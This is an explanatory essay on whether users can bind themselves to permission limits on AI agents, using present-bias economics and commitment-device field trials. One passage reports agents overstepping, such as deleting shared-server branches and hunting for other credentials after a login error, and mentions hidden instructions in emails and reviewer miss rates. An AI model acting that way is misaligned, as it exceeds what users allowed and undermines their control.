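# Can Users Precommit to Permission Limits on Their Own AI Agents?

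## What a permission limit is and what it means to bind yourself to one

An AI agent is a system that acts for a user through tools such as email, files, a browser or a payment card. What a personal agent may read, send, spend and delete is mostly up to its user, who can change their mind. Someone who starts with tight limits may loosen them a little each time the agent proves useful, and end up with an agent that is allowed to do things they would have refused on the first day. Whether a user can fix a limit in advance and then keep it is partly a question about software and partly one about people. Economists and philosophers had worked on the second question for decades before AI agents were available.

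### Agents and tool calls

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent deals directly with the world, for example by using a flight-booking site. Agents can also work from vague instructions, which traditional software cannot do. That flexibility is a large part of why permissions are hard to set. A user who types "sort out my dentist appointment" has not said whether the job includes emailing the dentist, so the agent will decide.

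Most current agents run on a large language model, which by itself only produces output for other software to read. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains how that output leads to action. The application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its details, such as "send email" with an address and a body. The application's own code then executes the call and sends the result back to the model, which either answers the user or makes another tool call. Because the application executes each call, it can first check the call against a rule and refuse to run it.

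### How users give permission today

A permission limit is a statement, written in advance, of what an agent may and may not do. Products offer several ways to put one into effect, often in combination.

The most familiar kind of permission limit is the runtime prompt, which appears while the agent works and asks the user to approve or deny one action. In a sample prompt Anthropic gives from its programming agent, Claude Code, the agent asks to run a project's tests. The user can approve, approve and not be asked again for that kind of command, approve and switch to automated review, or deny. The second and third options also change the limit itself.

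A standing rule is a reusable setting for a kind of action: "allow" (run it), "ask" (check with the user each time) or "never" (block it). In Claude Code, "never" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow", so a narrow permission cannot create an exception to a broad ban. Not every permission menu offers all three settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options for connected apps, ranging from asking before everything to allowing everything, but none that blocks an action outright.

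Users tire of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them, though that figure alone doesn't show whether users have stopped reading or most requests are reasonable. One response is automated review, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast filter passes most actions, and the reviewer reasons at length only about those the filter flags. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and prompts the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar system for its coding agent, Codex.

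A sandbox, by contrast, is a closed environment that restricts what the agent's commands can reach, whatever the model outputs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents it as a replacement for repeated permission prompts, since the agent can work freely within boundaries set in advance. OpenAI's Codex documentation separates the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask first.

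Finally, users can just tell the agent what not to do. This is the cheapest method and, on its own, the weakest. Anthropic warns that instructions to Claude Code shape what the model tries to do and leave what the software permits unchanged. Ordinary language can do more if something stands behind it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found six in which users write their limits as plain sentences. Four of those six use a model to turn the sentence into an internal rule. The same words can therefore be a request that the agent interprets for itself, or the source of a rule under outside enforcement, meaning enforcement by software or a person the agent cannot override. (A model may still garble the sentence while translating it.)

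### Fifty dollars a month

A user might give a personal assistant access to an email account and a payment card, and write, "read and draft, never send; spend at most $50 a month."

This works well for a week. Then a plumber needs a yes by noon while the user is in a meeting. The assistant has drafted a good reply and asks to send just that email, and the user agrees. The next week it asks to send a confirmation to the dentist. The user has now read a few dozen of its drafts and changed almost nothing, so they let it send appointment confirmations in general. In the fourth week a software subscription renews at $54, and the user approves it rather than let it lapse for being $4 over the limit. By the eighth week the assistant sends most routine mail and has a budget of $120, though the user never decided that an assistant with those powers was a good idea.

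The story above is an example of permission expansion, the gradual widening of what an agent may do, usually through many small grants. It differs from overreach, where the agent goes beyond the task the user gave it. In the story, the assistant asked for permission every time.

The two parts of the limit also need different kinds of enforcement. A rule that always blocks a single tool is enough to prevent sending. The budget requires a running total, because a rule that checks each purchase separately can't detect that a $12 order raises the month's spending from $46 to $58. A prepaid card with $50 on it would enforce the budget without relying on the agent to understand it.

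### Ulysses and the settings menu

A commitment device is an arrangement a person enters now to make a later choice harder, costlier or impossible. The standard example is Ulysses in the *Odyssey*. Circe warns him about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it anyway, so he has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and hold their course whatever he does. He struggles to get loose when the song starts, but the ropes hold him.

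Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, a review of the economics, add the condition that the person's main aim must be to carry out a plan of their own that they might otherwise wreck. Painting your nails with a bitter anti-biting varnish counts, but buying pink polish probably doesn't. By the same reasoning, the $50 cap is a commitment device if the user sets it to restrain their own future generosity, and an ordinary safety measure if they set it to guard against the assistant's mistakes, even though the settings page looks the same in both cases.

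A hard commitment blocks the later choice or puts a material penalty on it, and Ulysses' ropes are an extreme example. A soft commitment adds only a reminder, some effort or some embarrassment. Bryan and colleagues treat these as two ends of a spectrum. Their hard example is a savings account in which the saver loses interest for missing a monthly instalment, and their soft one is a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation".

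*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) sets out a stricter definition from the philosopher Jon Elster. Suppose a person will have the options *A* later if they do nothing now, and the options *B* if they bind themselves. They have committed themselves only if *B* is a proper subset of *A*, meaning that binding removes at least one option and adds none. Binding must also be easier than doing the right thing later without it. For Elster, a decision alone is never enough, because the person has to do something that changes the situation.

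An ordinary permission setting fails Elster's test. Anyone who can turn on "never send" can also turn it off, so every option that was open before is still open, and *B* = *A*. In Claude Code, the user can delete a rule from the permissions menu while the agent is working, and the change applies from the agent's next tool call.

The setting also fails under the broader definition, which requires only that the limit be made harder to loosen. Suppose an exception is worth *g* to the user when the question comes up, and avoiding the time and trouble of loosening the limit is worth *c*. The user loosens the limit whenever *g* > *c*. Loosening a normal setting takes a few clicks, so *c* is small and nearly any exception worth having gets through. With an "ask" rule, keeping the limit can take more effort than giving it up, because a user who refuses may have to refuse a similar prompt the next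 day, while choosing "always allow", where the product offers it, stops the prompts.

Anthropic lets an organisation impose managed settings on Claude Code that its staff cannot override. An employee under such a rule has not bound themselves, since someone else made the decision. But a user who wanted to bind themselves would need the same mechanism, with a second party controlling the setting. On a personal account, the user controls the setting, and nobody else can refuse when they want to lift the limit.

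A user can bind themselves against loosening a permission limit while staying free to tighten it at any time. This reduces the conflict between commitment and the ability to change permissions later, which security researchers often favor. Michael and Roesner, for example, count it as a gap in the literature that only six of their 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions after first setting them.

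Verbeek himself thinks Elster dismisses decisions too quickly. His Ulysses is an office worker who has to walk past a bar called the Sirens on his way home to Penelope. Verbeek argues that people make plans partly to avoid last-minute mistakes, which works only if they don't readily reconsider those plans. Once Ulysses has decided to go home, he has a reason to keep walking even if he would now rather have a beer. If Verbeek is right, a user who writes "never send" has some reason to stick to it from that moment, even if no lock enforces it. But this protection is weak. Verbeek grants that the plan makes entering the bar irrational but not impossible, and he allows people to reopen a plan when they learn something new. With an agent, almost every request for an exception brings new information, such as the plumber's deadline or the month of good drafts.

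The earlier self may also be the wrong one to trust. Pelc (2026) raises this problem in *Ulysses Unbound* by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Bryan and colleagues raise it with a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. Let *B*₁ and *C*₁ be the benefit and cost of running as Rachel judges them on the road. The contract keeps her running only if *B*₁ + 1000 > *C*₁. Whether it helps her depends on the true benefit and cost, and she may well know more about the cost while running than she did when she signed. Similarly, an agent's user may have to guess on the first day how well the assistant writes but know after six weeks of using it.

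Verbeek gives the example of Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls revolting but can see from older boys that he will soon feel otherwise. Mark should not bind himself to a life without girls, because he has no reason to distrust the judgment he expects to have at sixteen. A user who expects to learn that the assistant is reliable is like Mark. A user who expects to be tired at eleven at night, with one more prompt to answer before bed, is more like Ulysses, because they have reason to distrust their later judgment, even though both users end up pressing the same button. Economists call one version of this problem present bias, which means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now.

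Commitment has another meaning in writing about agents. Chan and colleagues use "commitment devices" for mechanisms that enforce promises between agents, such as escrow payments or smart contracts (agreements that execute as code on a blockchain), so that parties who could not otherwise trust each other can cooperate. If an assistant puts $50 in escrow to reassure a seller, the escrow backs its promise to the seller but doesn't stop the user from raising the budget to $120. Such strategic arrangements are outside the question of whether users can bind themselves, and Bryan and colleagues also exclude them from their definition.

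### One question in three parts

A permission limit matters only if it stops some action the user would otherwise have allowed. A $50 cap makes no difference if the user would never have let the assistant spend more than $20, and a rule that the assistant must ask first makes no difference if the user approves every request.

A binding permission limit stays in place even if the user later wants to loosen it. The difficulty is that users can change their own settings, which matters even when the agent behaves perfectly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other areas, such as savings accounts, gyms, phones and gambling sites. No field trial of a binding, long-term permission limit on an AI agent appears to exist, so applying findings from those areas to agents is an inference.

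Whether the agent obeys a permission limit does not depend on the user's resolve. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another agent ran into a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials it could use. Automated review catches many such actions, but Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

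A limit that binds the assistant may not bind the user, and vice versa. A "never send" rule in software that the user controls might stop the assistant every time, yet the user could remove it in seconds. If the user gives a friend the only password to the settings page, the user can't remove the rule, but the assistant may still send the email if the rule is only a written instruction that it has to interpret. The two problems overlap when an agent can edit its own permissions, which Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks by default. They also overlap, to a lesser degree, when the agent is the one asking for an exception.

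## The theory of present bias and when advance limits help

A person can abandon a plan even when everything turns out as they expected. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when this happens for someone who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over the coming years and can revise the plan later. If they discount the future at a constant rate, they keep to the plan, because in 1956 they weigh consumption in 1957 against consumption in 1958 the same way they will in 1957. Under any other pattern of discounting, they will generally want to change the plan later.

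Present bias is the most familiar departure from a constant discount rate. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of an unpleasant job that will take seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February, nearly everyone would choose April 1, but when that day arrives, most people would rather put the job off.

Economists built this theory for saving, chores and treats, not for the permissions of AI agents.

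### Saving eight now and paying ten later

The standard model, beta-delta discounting, has two parameters. At time *t*, a person values a stream of costs and benefits *u* as

*U*ₜ = *u*ₜ + β(δ*u*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₜ₊₂ + δ³*u*ₜ₊₃ + …)

Delta (δ) measures ordinary impatience, which applies at the same rate to every period of waiting. Beta (β) is a further discount on everything in the future. If β = 1, the person discounts at a constant rate and keeps to their plans. If β is below 1, they have present bias.

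Suppose that letting an assistant send email unchecked would save the user 8 units of effort immediately but require 10 units later to clear up after a bad message. Take δ = 1 and β = 0.7, a value that Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, bases on typical estimates. If the user considers the question a day ahead, both the saving and the cleanup lie in the future. The saving counts as 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and the cleanup as 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the user decides to refuse. The next day, the saving is immediate and counts as the full 8, while the cleanup still counts as 7, so the user says yes.

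More generally, if a grant brings an immediate benefit *b* and a later harm *h*, the user reverses their earlier judgment when β*h* < *b* < *h*. With β = 0.7 and *h* = 10, this happens when the benefit is between 7 and 10. Below 7, the user will refuse even without a limit, and above 10, they would have approved the grant the day before too. An advance limit therefore helps only with requests whose benefit is between 7 and 10, and it leaves the user worse off if it also blocks those above 10.

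### Friction and delay

The simplest way to stop the grant is to add friction to loosening the limit. If the user feels a friction of *c* immediately, they compare 8 − *c* with 7, so any friction above 1 is enough. But a grant that saves 9.5 needs a friction above 2.5, and stopping every bad grant in this example takes a friction of about 3.

Friction also reduces the value of good grants. Suppose a grant saves the user 11 now and loses them 10 later, a net gain of 1. With a friction of 3, the user still approves it, because the immediate gain of 11 − 3 = 8 exceeds the 7 at which they value the later loss. The friction has correctly separated good requests from bad ones, but it has turned this grant's net gain of 1 into a net loss of 2.

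A loosening delay makes a user wait between asking for a wider limit and receiving it, while tightening takes effect at once. It works without making requests a nuisance. A user who must ask today for a permission that starts tomorrow makes the same comparison as the day before, 5.6 against 7, and doesn't ask. The user does ask for the grant that saves 11, because 7.7 is more than 7, and gets it with no extra burden.

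*Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) built this mechanism into a model of saving. The consumer can hold money in an ordinary account or in an illiquid asset, which they must start to sell one period before they receive the proceeds. Keeping wealth in the illiquid asset prevents the consumer from later spending it on impulse. Laibson notes that he could instead have assumed instant access with a sufficiently high transaction cost, a version of the same device that relies on friction.

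The delay can also eliminate a grant's benefit, as when a plumber needs an answer by noon and won't wait until tomorrow. And the formula doesn't fix the length of a period. If "now" lasts all afternoon for a user, the benefit is still in the present after a ten-minute wait, so the wait has no effect.

The timing of the user's final decision also matters. Suppose a product asks the user to confirm the change after the waiting period. A user who overrates their own resolve might file the request just in case, expecting to confirm it only if it still seems wise. When the product asks for confirmation, the saving is immediate again, and the user compares 8 with 7.

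A delay can also fail if there is a way around it. In Laibson's model, selling the illiquid asset or borrowing against it takes one period. If consumers could borrow immediately, the asset would not restrain their spending. Laibson suggests that financial innovation may have contributed to falling American savings rates by making wealth easier to access. Similarly, a user who must wait a day to let one assistant send email may be able to connect a second assistant in two minutes.

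### Whether users see it coming

Economists call people sophisticated if they know that their later selves will have present bias, and naive if they expect to behave tomorrow as they now want to. On the day before the email decision, the naive user expects to refuse and sees no reason to lock anything. The sophisticated user expects to approve and would accept a lock if it had no drawbacks.

Most people are probably somewhere between the two. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) describes this partial naivety with a third number, β̂, the person's belief about their own future β. Users who know they are biased but underestimate how much can choose too weak a remedy, or none. Suppose the true β is 0.7. A user who believes it is 0.85 forecasts a comparison of 8 with 8.5, so they expect to refuse and see no need for a remedy. A user who believes it is 0.75 forecasts 8 against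 7.5 and expects to give in, but concludes that a friction of slightly more than 0.5 will be enough, when they need more than 1.

Partial naivety can also keep the user from setting a limit at all. Writing rules takes effort now and brings a benefit later, and people with present bias tend to put off such tasks. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that however slightly a person underestimates their bias, there is some set of tasks on which they will procrastinate forever. They also find that adding an option can lead a person to procrastinate. Someone might sign up at once for a pension plan with a single fund, but if it has several, they keep planning to work out the best one soon. Likewise, a user who plans to review every connected account at the weekend may never switch on the one setting that would have stopped the assistant from sending mail.

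Users might eventually notice that they keep giving in. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect this learning to be slow, and they doubt that people carry the lesson from one situation to the next.

In Strotz's account, someone who does foresee the problem has two strategies. One is a hard commitment, which he calls precommitment. The other is "consistent planning", choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. For example, a user who knows they will approve a $54 renewal could set the monthly budget at $60 from the start, accepting a slightly looser limit that they will keep to.

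Without such a strategy, self-knowledge can make things worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a person who has one free cinema ticket and four Saturdays on which to use it. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With β = ½, a naive person waits through the first two weeks, expecting to see the last film. In week three they compare 8 now with half of 13, which is 6.5, and see the third film. A sophisticated person reasons backwards. They know they would go in week three, so in week two they would compare 5 with half of 8 and go then. In week one they therefore compare 3 with half of 5 and see the worst film.

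A user who is sure they'll let the assistant send mail by the end of the month might reason the same way and allow it today. The cinema example has only one ticket, though, and when people choose repeatedly, the result can be the opposite. O'Donoghue and Rabin think knowing about the weakness helps in most real situations.

### Ten harmless permissions

A user without present bias can still end up with an assistant that is allowed to do too much, because permissions combine. The abilities to read private mail and to post on websites are each useful, but an assistant with both can publish the mail.

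Suppose each permission is worth 3 to the user, and every pair of permissions held together carries an expected loss of 1. A set of *n* permissions contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so its net value is

3*n* − *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten permissions bring in 30 and lose 45, so the user ends up 15 worse off than with none. Four permissions would have netted 12 − 6 = 6, the most this user can get. Three also net 6, because the fourth only breaks even. The tenth permission adds nine pairs, so it brings in 3 and loses 9. But a user who considers each permission by itself sees only a gain of 3.

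Present bias would do much less damage here. If the benefit of each permission is immediate and the losses come later, a user with β = 0.7 who did count the pairs would accept permission number *n* as long as 3 is more than 0.7(*n* − 1). They would stop at five permissions with a net benefit of 5, which is 1 less than the best result.

A loosening delay doesn't help a user who ignores how pairs of permissions interact, because a permission that looks worth 3 today will look worth 3 tomorrow. A cap on the number of permissions, a ban on particular combinations, or just a chance to see all ten together would help. This user may not need a lock, because once they understand the total, they don't want to grant too many. Dropping six of the ten raises the total from −15 to 6.

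### Whether the user has simply learned

The most innocent explanation for widening permissions is that the assistant has turned out to be good. A sensible user should respond to that.

Suppose each email sent unchecked saves the user $1 and each bad one costs $20, so that unchecked sending is worthwhile if fewer than one email in twenty is bad. The user first guesses that one in ten is bad, with about as much confidence as if they had seen ten drafts and found one bad. They then read *n* more drafts, all good. By the usual rule for updating beliefs, their estimate falls to 1/(10 + *n*), which drops below one in twenty at the eleventh good draft. A user who allows unchecked sending at that point is doing what they would have agreed to on the first day, given such a record, so the change does not show present bias. A lock that held them to the first day's rule would only cost them money.

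However, the evidence has to be relevant to the power the user is granting. Eleven good replies to a dentist are decent evidence of how the assistant handles routine mail, but very weak evidence of what it will do when a stranger's email contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox. Such emails might be rare enough that a user could read a thousand drafts without encountering one.

Learning and a failure of resolve are hard to tell apart by watching what people do. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a person who becomes fat from eating potato chips. The person may have a self-control problem, or may enjoy the chips enough to accept the weight. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but the person is eating too many only if the first is true. A log of permissions that widen month by month could likewise reflect either learning or a failure of resolve.

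The most direct test varies only the starting date, offering some users a permission that starts immediately and others the same permission starting next week. A user who has learned that the assistant is reliable should give about the same answer to either offer, provided the benefit doesn't expire in the meantime. In the email example, a user with present bias would accept the immediate permission and decline the later one.

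Another test is to have users write down, on the first day, what record would justify a wider limit. If they later widen it because they have learned, their grants should follow that rule, and they should tighten the limit after a mistake about as readily as they loosened it after a success. Widening the limit before the agent has that record suggests a failure of resolve but doesn't prove it, because the plumber's deadline makes a permission more valuable that morning. A user who has overlooked how permissions combine would instead accept each of ten requests separately, then refuse the same ten as a package.

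A user who chooses a lock with no other benefit probably expects present bias, because someone who doesn't expect to change their mind for bad reasons gains nothing by restricting themselves. A user who declines the lock may have no bias or may be naive about it. The economist David Freeman shows a way to tell naive people from sophisticated ones without offering them a lock. One extra opportunity to do a task can lead a naive person to finish it even later and a sophisticated person to finish it even earlier, although neither uses the extra opportunity. In principle, researchers could try this with users who have been meaning to tighten their agent's permissions.

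### How much freedom to leave

If some requests are worth granting and others aren't, the user has to decide how much freedom to leave their later self. Suppose again that each grant does 10 units of harm later, and that the immediate benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 13. A user with β = 0.7 and no limit grants every request with a benefit above 7. The losses on requests between 7 and 10 cancel the gains on those between 10 and 13, so a total ban and total freedom are equally good. A ban is ideal if the benefits never exceed 10, but it is a bad idea if they range up to 20, because the gains from total freedom are then about eleven times the losses.

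*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) studies rules that only partly restrict a person's later choices. In its model, a person sets a rule, then learns how urgently they need money (θ), and then divides their money between consumption now (*c*) and later (*k*). When setting the rule, they want to maximise the average of θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* measure the satisfaction from each period's consumption. When spending, they maximise θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*) instead. Only the later self observes θ, so a rule such as "spend more only if you really need to" is useless. The earlier self can only choose which divisions of the money to leave available.

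With two possible levels of urgency, the best rule lets spending vary when the ratio of the lower level to the higher is below β, and fixes spending when the ratio is above β. Suppose β = 0.7 and quiet and busy months are equally likely. If θ is 0.8 in a quiet month and 1.2 in a busy one, the ratio is 0.67, so the best rule lets spending vary. If θ is 0.9 and 1.1, the ratio is 0.82. The months then differ too little for flexibility to be worth the temptation it creates, so the best rule fixes the same spending for both.

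When urgency can take any value in a range, the candidate for a simple rule is a minimum savings requirement that lets the saver choose freely above the minimum. Amador and colleagues find that people above a certain level of urgency should all have the same allocation. If they were free to choose, those with the most urgent needs would spend more than their earlier selves would want at any level of urgency, so freedom at that end of the range has no value. Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to caps on government spending. A monthly cap on an assistant's purchases similarly limits total spending while leaving choices below the limit free.

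A threshold isn't always the best rule. Amador and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for when it is, which concerns how likely the various levels of urgency are. They also show how a threshold can fail when there are three levels and the middle one is rare. Making the middle option deliberately wasteful can then help, because it keeps people with less urgent needs from choosing it. Economists call this money-burning. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of Amador and colleagues' results and showed that money-burning can be part of the best arrangement even with two levels of urgency. In *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, they use this to explain why savings accounts charge for early withdrawals. Friction can therefore be worthwhile when nobody can observe whether an exception is justified.

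Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, consider a decision-maker who knows more than the person setting the rule but always leans towards doing too much. If an audit is possible and cheap enough, the best rule lets the decision-maker do anything up to a threshold. When the threshold is far too restrictive, they can ask for an audit and take whatever action it supports. For a user's spending limit, this could mean a $50 cap plus a friend who will approve a larger payment after seeing the plumber's invoice, though the payment would have to wait until the friend is available.

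### Why few people buy commitments

Laibson's 2015 paper starts from the fact that there is very little trade in locks and penalties that people could use to restrict themselves, though one might expect a lot if present bias is common. In most experiments, only a minority of people choose to restrict themselves, and they rarely pay much to do so. Strotz had already proposed that people avoid such restrictions because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities and will pay to keep their options open.

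Laibson quantified this with a model of a single unpleasant task. The effort required varies unpredictably from day to day, and each day of delay costs a fixed amount. Before the first day, the person can commit to doing the task on day one, however much effort it takes. In his main example, the effort costs between $0 and $40, averaging $20, each day of delay costs $5, and β is 0.7.

Solving his equations for this case shows why the person declines the deadline. Without it, they wait for a day when the job costs less than about $14.70, and they can expect to pay about $16 in total, including the cost of delay. With the deadline, they pay $20 on average because they lose the chance to pick a cheaper day. A person with no present bias would do the job on any day when it cost less than $20 and would expect to pay $15. The deadline would therefore add about $4 to the person's expected cost to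 address a bias that costs them about $1.

The deadline is worth having for some other combinations of numbers, but Laibson finds that this range shrinks easily. It narrows if the person believes their β is 0.85, and most of it disappears if arranging the deadline takes $5 worth of money and trouble, even for someone with perfect self-knowledge. He concludes that a demand for commitment is "a special case rather than the general case", although people may be attracted to commitment devices that are free or nearly free.

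These figures are for chores and don't carry over to permissions, where the temptation is an immediate saving, but the reasoning does. A user could lock an assistant's settings with one tick but would still lose flexibility. A lock that blocks all sending for a year removes a great deal of flexibility. On this account, more people should accept a lock that stops them from raising a budget on the same day, because it removes much less.

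The users who most need binding permission limits may be the least likely to ask for them. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes how people may join an organisation because its members have done well in the past, without knowing that its restrictions are the reason. A user might likewise choose an assistant because its other users seem happy with it, and so get a delay on loosening permissions that they would never have requested.

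### Which self should decide

All of this assumes that the earlier judgment is better, and it's not obvious why it should be. Strotz, who started the subject, didn't think it was. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers, the eldest of whom controls an estate but will be the next to die. The eldest can tie up the money in an irrevocable trust, but it is hard to see why his preferences should outrank the next brother's. Elster's definition of commitment doesn't settle this, since a foolish vow can remove options as effectively as a wise one.

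Psychiatry has a harder version of the dispute. In a Ulysses contract, a patient with an episodic illness such as bipolar disorder asks doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Critics object that the later refusal will also be the patient's own decision. Defenders reply that the illness may take away the capacity to decide, and that the patient, when well, knows this from experience. That reply is of limited use for permission settings, because a tired user who approves a prompt at eleven at night is still competent to make decisions about their own email.

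Courts don't automatically hold people to limits their earlier selves set. Laibson's 1997 paper considers a contract that would fine a person for not saving. American courts will generally refuse to enforce such a fine, because the other party has lost nothing. The later self could also talk the other party into changing the terms. Similarly, a user who gives a friend the password to the settings page could later talk the friend into giving it back.

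O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that judging the welfare of people whose earlier and later selves disagree is a problem in principle, and they refer readers to the economist Thomas Schelling's discussion of it. They take a long-run view, imagining a period before any of the choices, when the person has nothing to gain immediately and weighs all later dates equally. On this view, the grant with a benefit of 8 and a harm of 10 is a net loss of 2. Someone who sides with the later self could fairly object that this builds the earlier self's point of view into the definition of welfare.

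They also mention a stricter standard that avoids taking sides between a person's earlier and later selves. One outcome is better than another if the person would prefer it, or at least not mind it, at every date. This standard doesn't justify blocking a single email grant, because the user values the grant at 1 when making it. But suppose the user makes the same grant on ten days running, and the cost of each arrives the next day. On the first day they gain 8, on each of the next nine they gain 8 and lose 10, and on the day after that they lose 10. With β = 0.7, the whole sequence is worth 8 − 0.7 × 28 = −11.6 to the user on day one. Every later day brings a net loss. So at every date, even when they are saying yes, the user would prefer never to have made any of the grants. A limit on a recurring temptation can therefore be justified without giving the earlier self special authority.

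Strotz offers a practical rule for one-off exceptions. He would trust a person to divide things between two future dates, provided neither is close enough to tempt them. He distrusts decisions that bring satisfaction now and drawbacks later. By that standard, a user is well placed today to decide what their assistant may do from next month. The rule also gives some reason to doubt a ban written in anger on the evening after a bad email, since the relief is immediate and the inconvenience comes later.

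## Field trials of commitment devices in saving, health and exercise

If the theory of present bias is right, few people will pay to restrict their own choices, and some of those who do will pick a restriction that is too weak. Economists have tested both predictions by offering commitment devices to bank customers, smokers, students and office workers, but none of these trials involved an AI agent.

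In the better trials, researchers chose at random who would be offered a commitment device. They then compared everyone who was offered one, including those who turned it down, with everyone who was not. Comparing people who signed up with everyone else would be misleading, because someone who signs a contract to quit smoking probably wanted to quit more than most smokers do.

### A savings account with a lock

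Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed an account called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits) with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines, for their study *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). Each client chose a target date or amount and could not withdraw money until reaching it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so clients gained nothing financially by accepting the restriction. The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but required a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's letter as proof. No client used these exceptions in the first six months.

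The trial covered 1,777 current and former clients. Marketers visited some of them at home or at work, discussed their savings goals and offered them the account. A second group received the same visit without the offer, and a third received no visit. Of the 710 clients who could open the account, 202 (28.4%) did.

After a year, savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group with no visit, a difference equal to 81% of what clients had held at the start. But if the account had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten, and the gap between the offer group and the group that had only the visit could easily be due to chance. A few large savers can swing an average, and the evidence is clearer on whether clients increased their savings at all. Clients assigned to the offer were 10.2 percentage points more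 likely to have done so than clients with no visit, and 5.6 points more likely than those who had only the visit.

Half of the accounts never grew beyond the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. The lock stopped withdrawals, but it couldn't make anyone put money in. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that some clients knew themselves well enough to sign up but not well enough to see that they would also need help with the deposits. The bank offered automatic transfers, which would have provided that help, and only two of the 202 clients chose them. (Many said they used their ordinary accounts too little for transfers to make sense.)

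Clients whose lock ended seemed happy with it. In 109 of the 110 accounts that passed their chosen date within the year, the client left the money where it was. But Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's follow-up, *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006), found that after 32 months the gain in savings had fallen from 81% to 33%, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Only 26 clients had used the money for the goal they first named.

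The follow-up offers several explanations. The bank did not keep promoting the account, so a client who had reached one goal had no prompt to set another. Perhaps, if a commitment can be undone in the future, "the present self wins in the long run". Clients may also have found that they had saved more than they wanted to. The evidence leans against this explanation, because people who had received the offer were more likely than others to say they regretted spending and wished they had saved more.

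### Cigarette money

SEED clients risked only a delay in getting their money. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank to test a harsher contract. Marketers approached smokers in the street and offered some of them an account called CARES. Smokers opened it with at least 50 pesos ($1) and could add money for six months but not withdraw any. The bank then tested their urine for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest. If they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

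Of 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. For most of the 781, the offer included weekly visits from a bank employee to collect deposits. Take-up was 11.9% with this service and 4.3% without it.

The test at twelve months was more informative because the bank had by then returned or given away all the money, so nobody had a financial reason to pass, and the smokers learned of the test only a day or two ahead. The pass rate was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher among people who had received the offer than in the control group, depending on how the researchers counted those who didn't take the test. Between 9% and 15% of the control group had quit, so the offer raised quitting by roughly a third.

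That estimate is imprecise. An increase of 3.5 points among 781 people would mean about 27 extra quitters. But only 21 of the 83 people who signed passed the test at twelve months, and some of them would have quit anyway. Either the offer also encouraged a few people who turned it down, which Giné and colleagues consider possible, or chance has inflated the number. They also can't separate the effect of the threat of losing money from that of the weekly visits, since a smoker might be embarrassed to meet the collector smelling of cigarettes. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.

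The same trial offered another 603 smokers a much softer device, a wallet-sized card with a picture such as a blackened lung, meant to remind them of the risks. More than 99% took one. The cards had no detectable effect on quitting, and a year later only 6% of the smokers said they were actively using them. The trial was too small to establish that the contract worked better than the cards, but it shows that near-universal acceptance of a free device can be weak evidence that people will use it or benefit from it.

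For many who quit, the effect ended with the contract. Of the 29 people who passed at six months, 14 passed again at twelve months. One woman who worked in a bar stayed off cigarettes for a year, long enough to recover her savings, and then relapsed. She told interviewers that fear of losing the money had helped her refuse the cigarettes customers and colleagues kept offering, and that this incentive disappeared when the programme ended.

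### Deadlines and gym visits

People can also choose a binding but badly designed commitment. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reports a study of 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT who each had to write three short papers. One class had fixed, evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other class set their own deadlines at the start of the course and would lose 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late.

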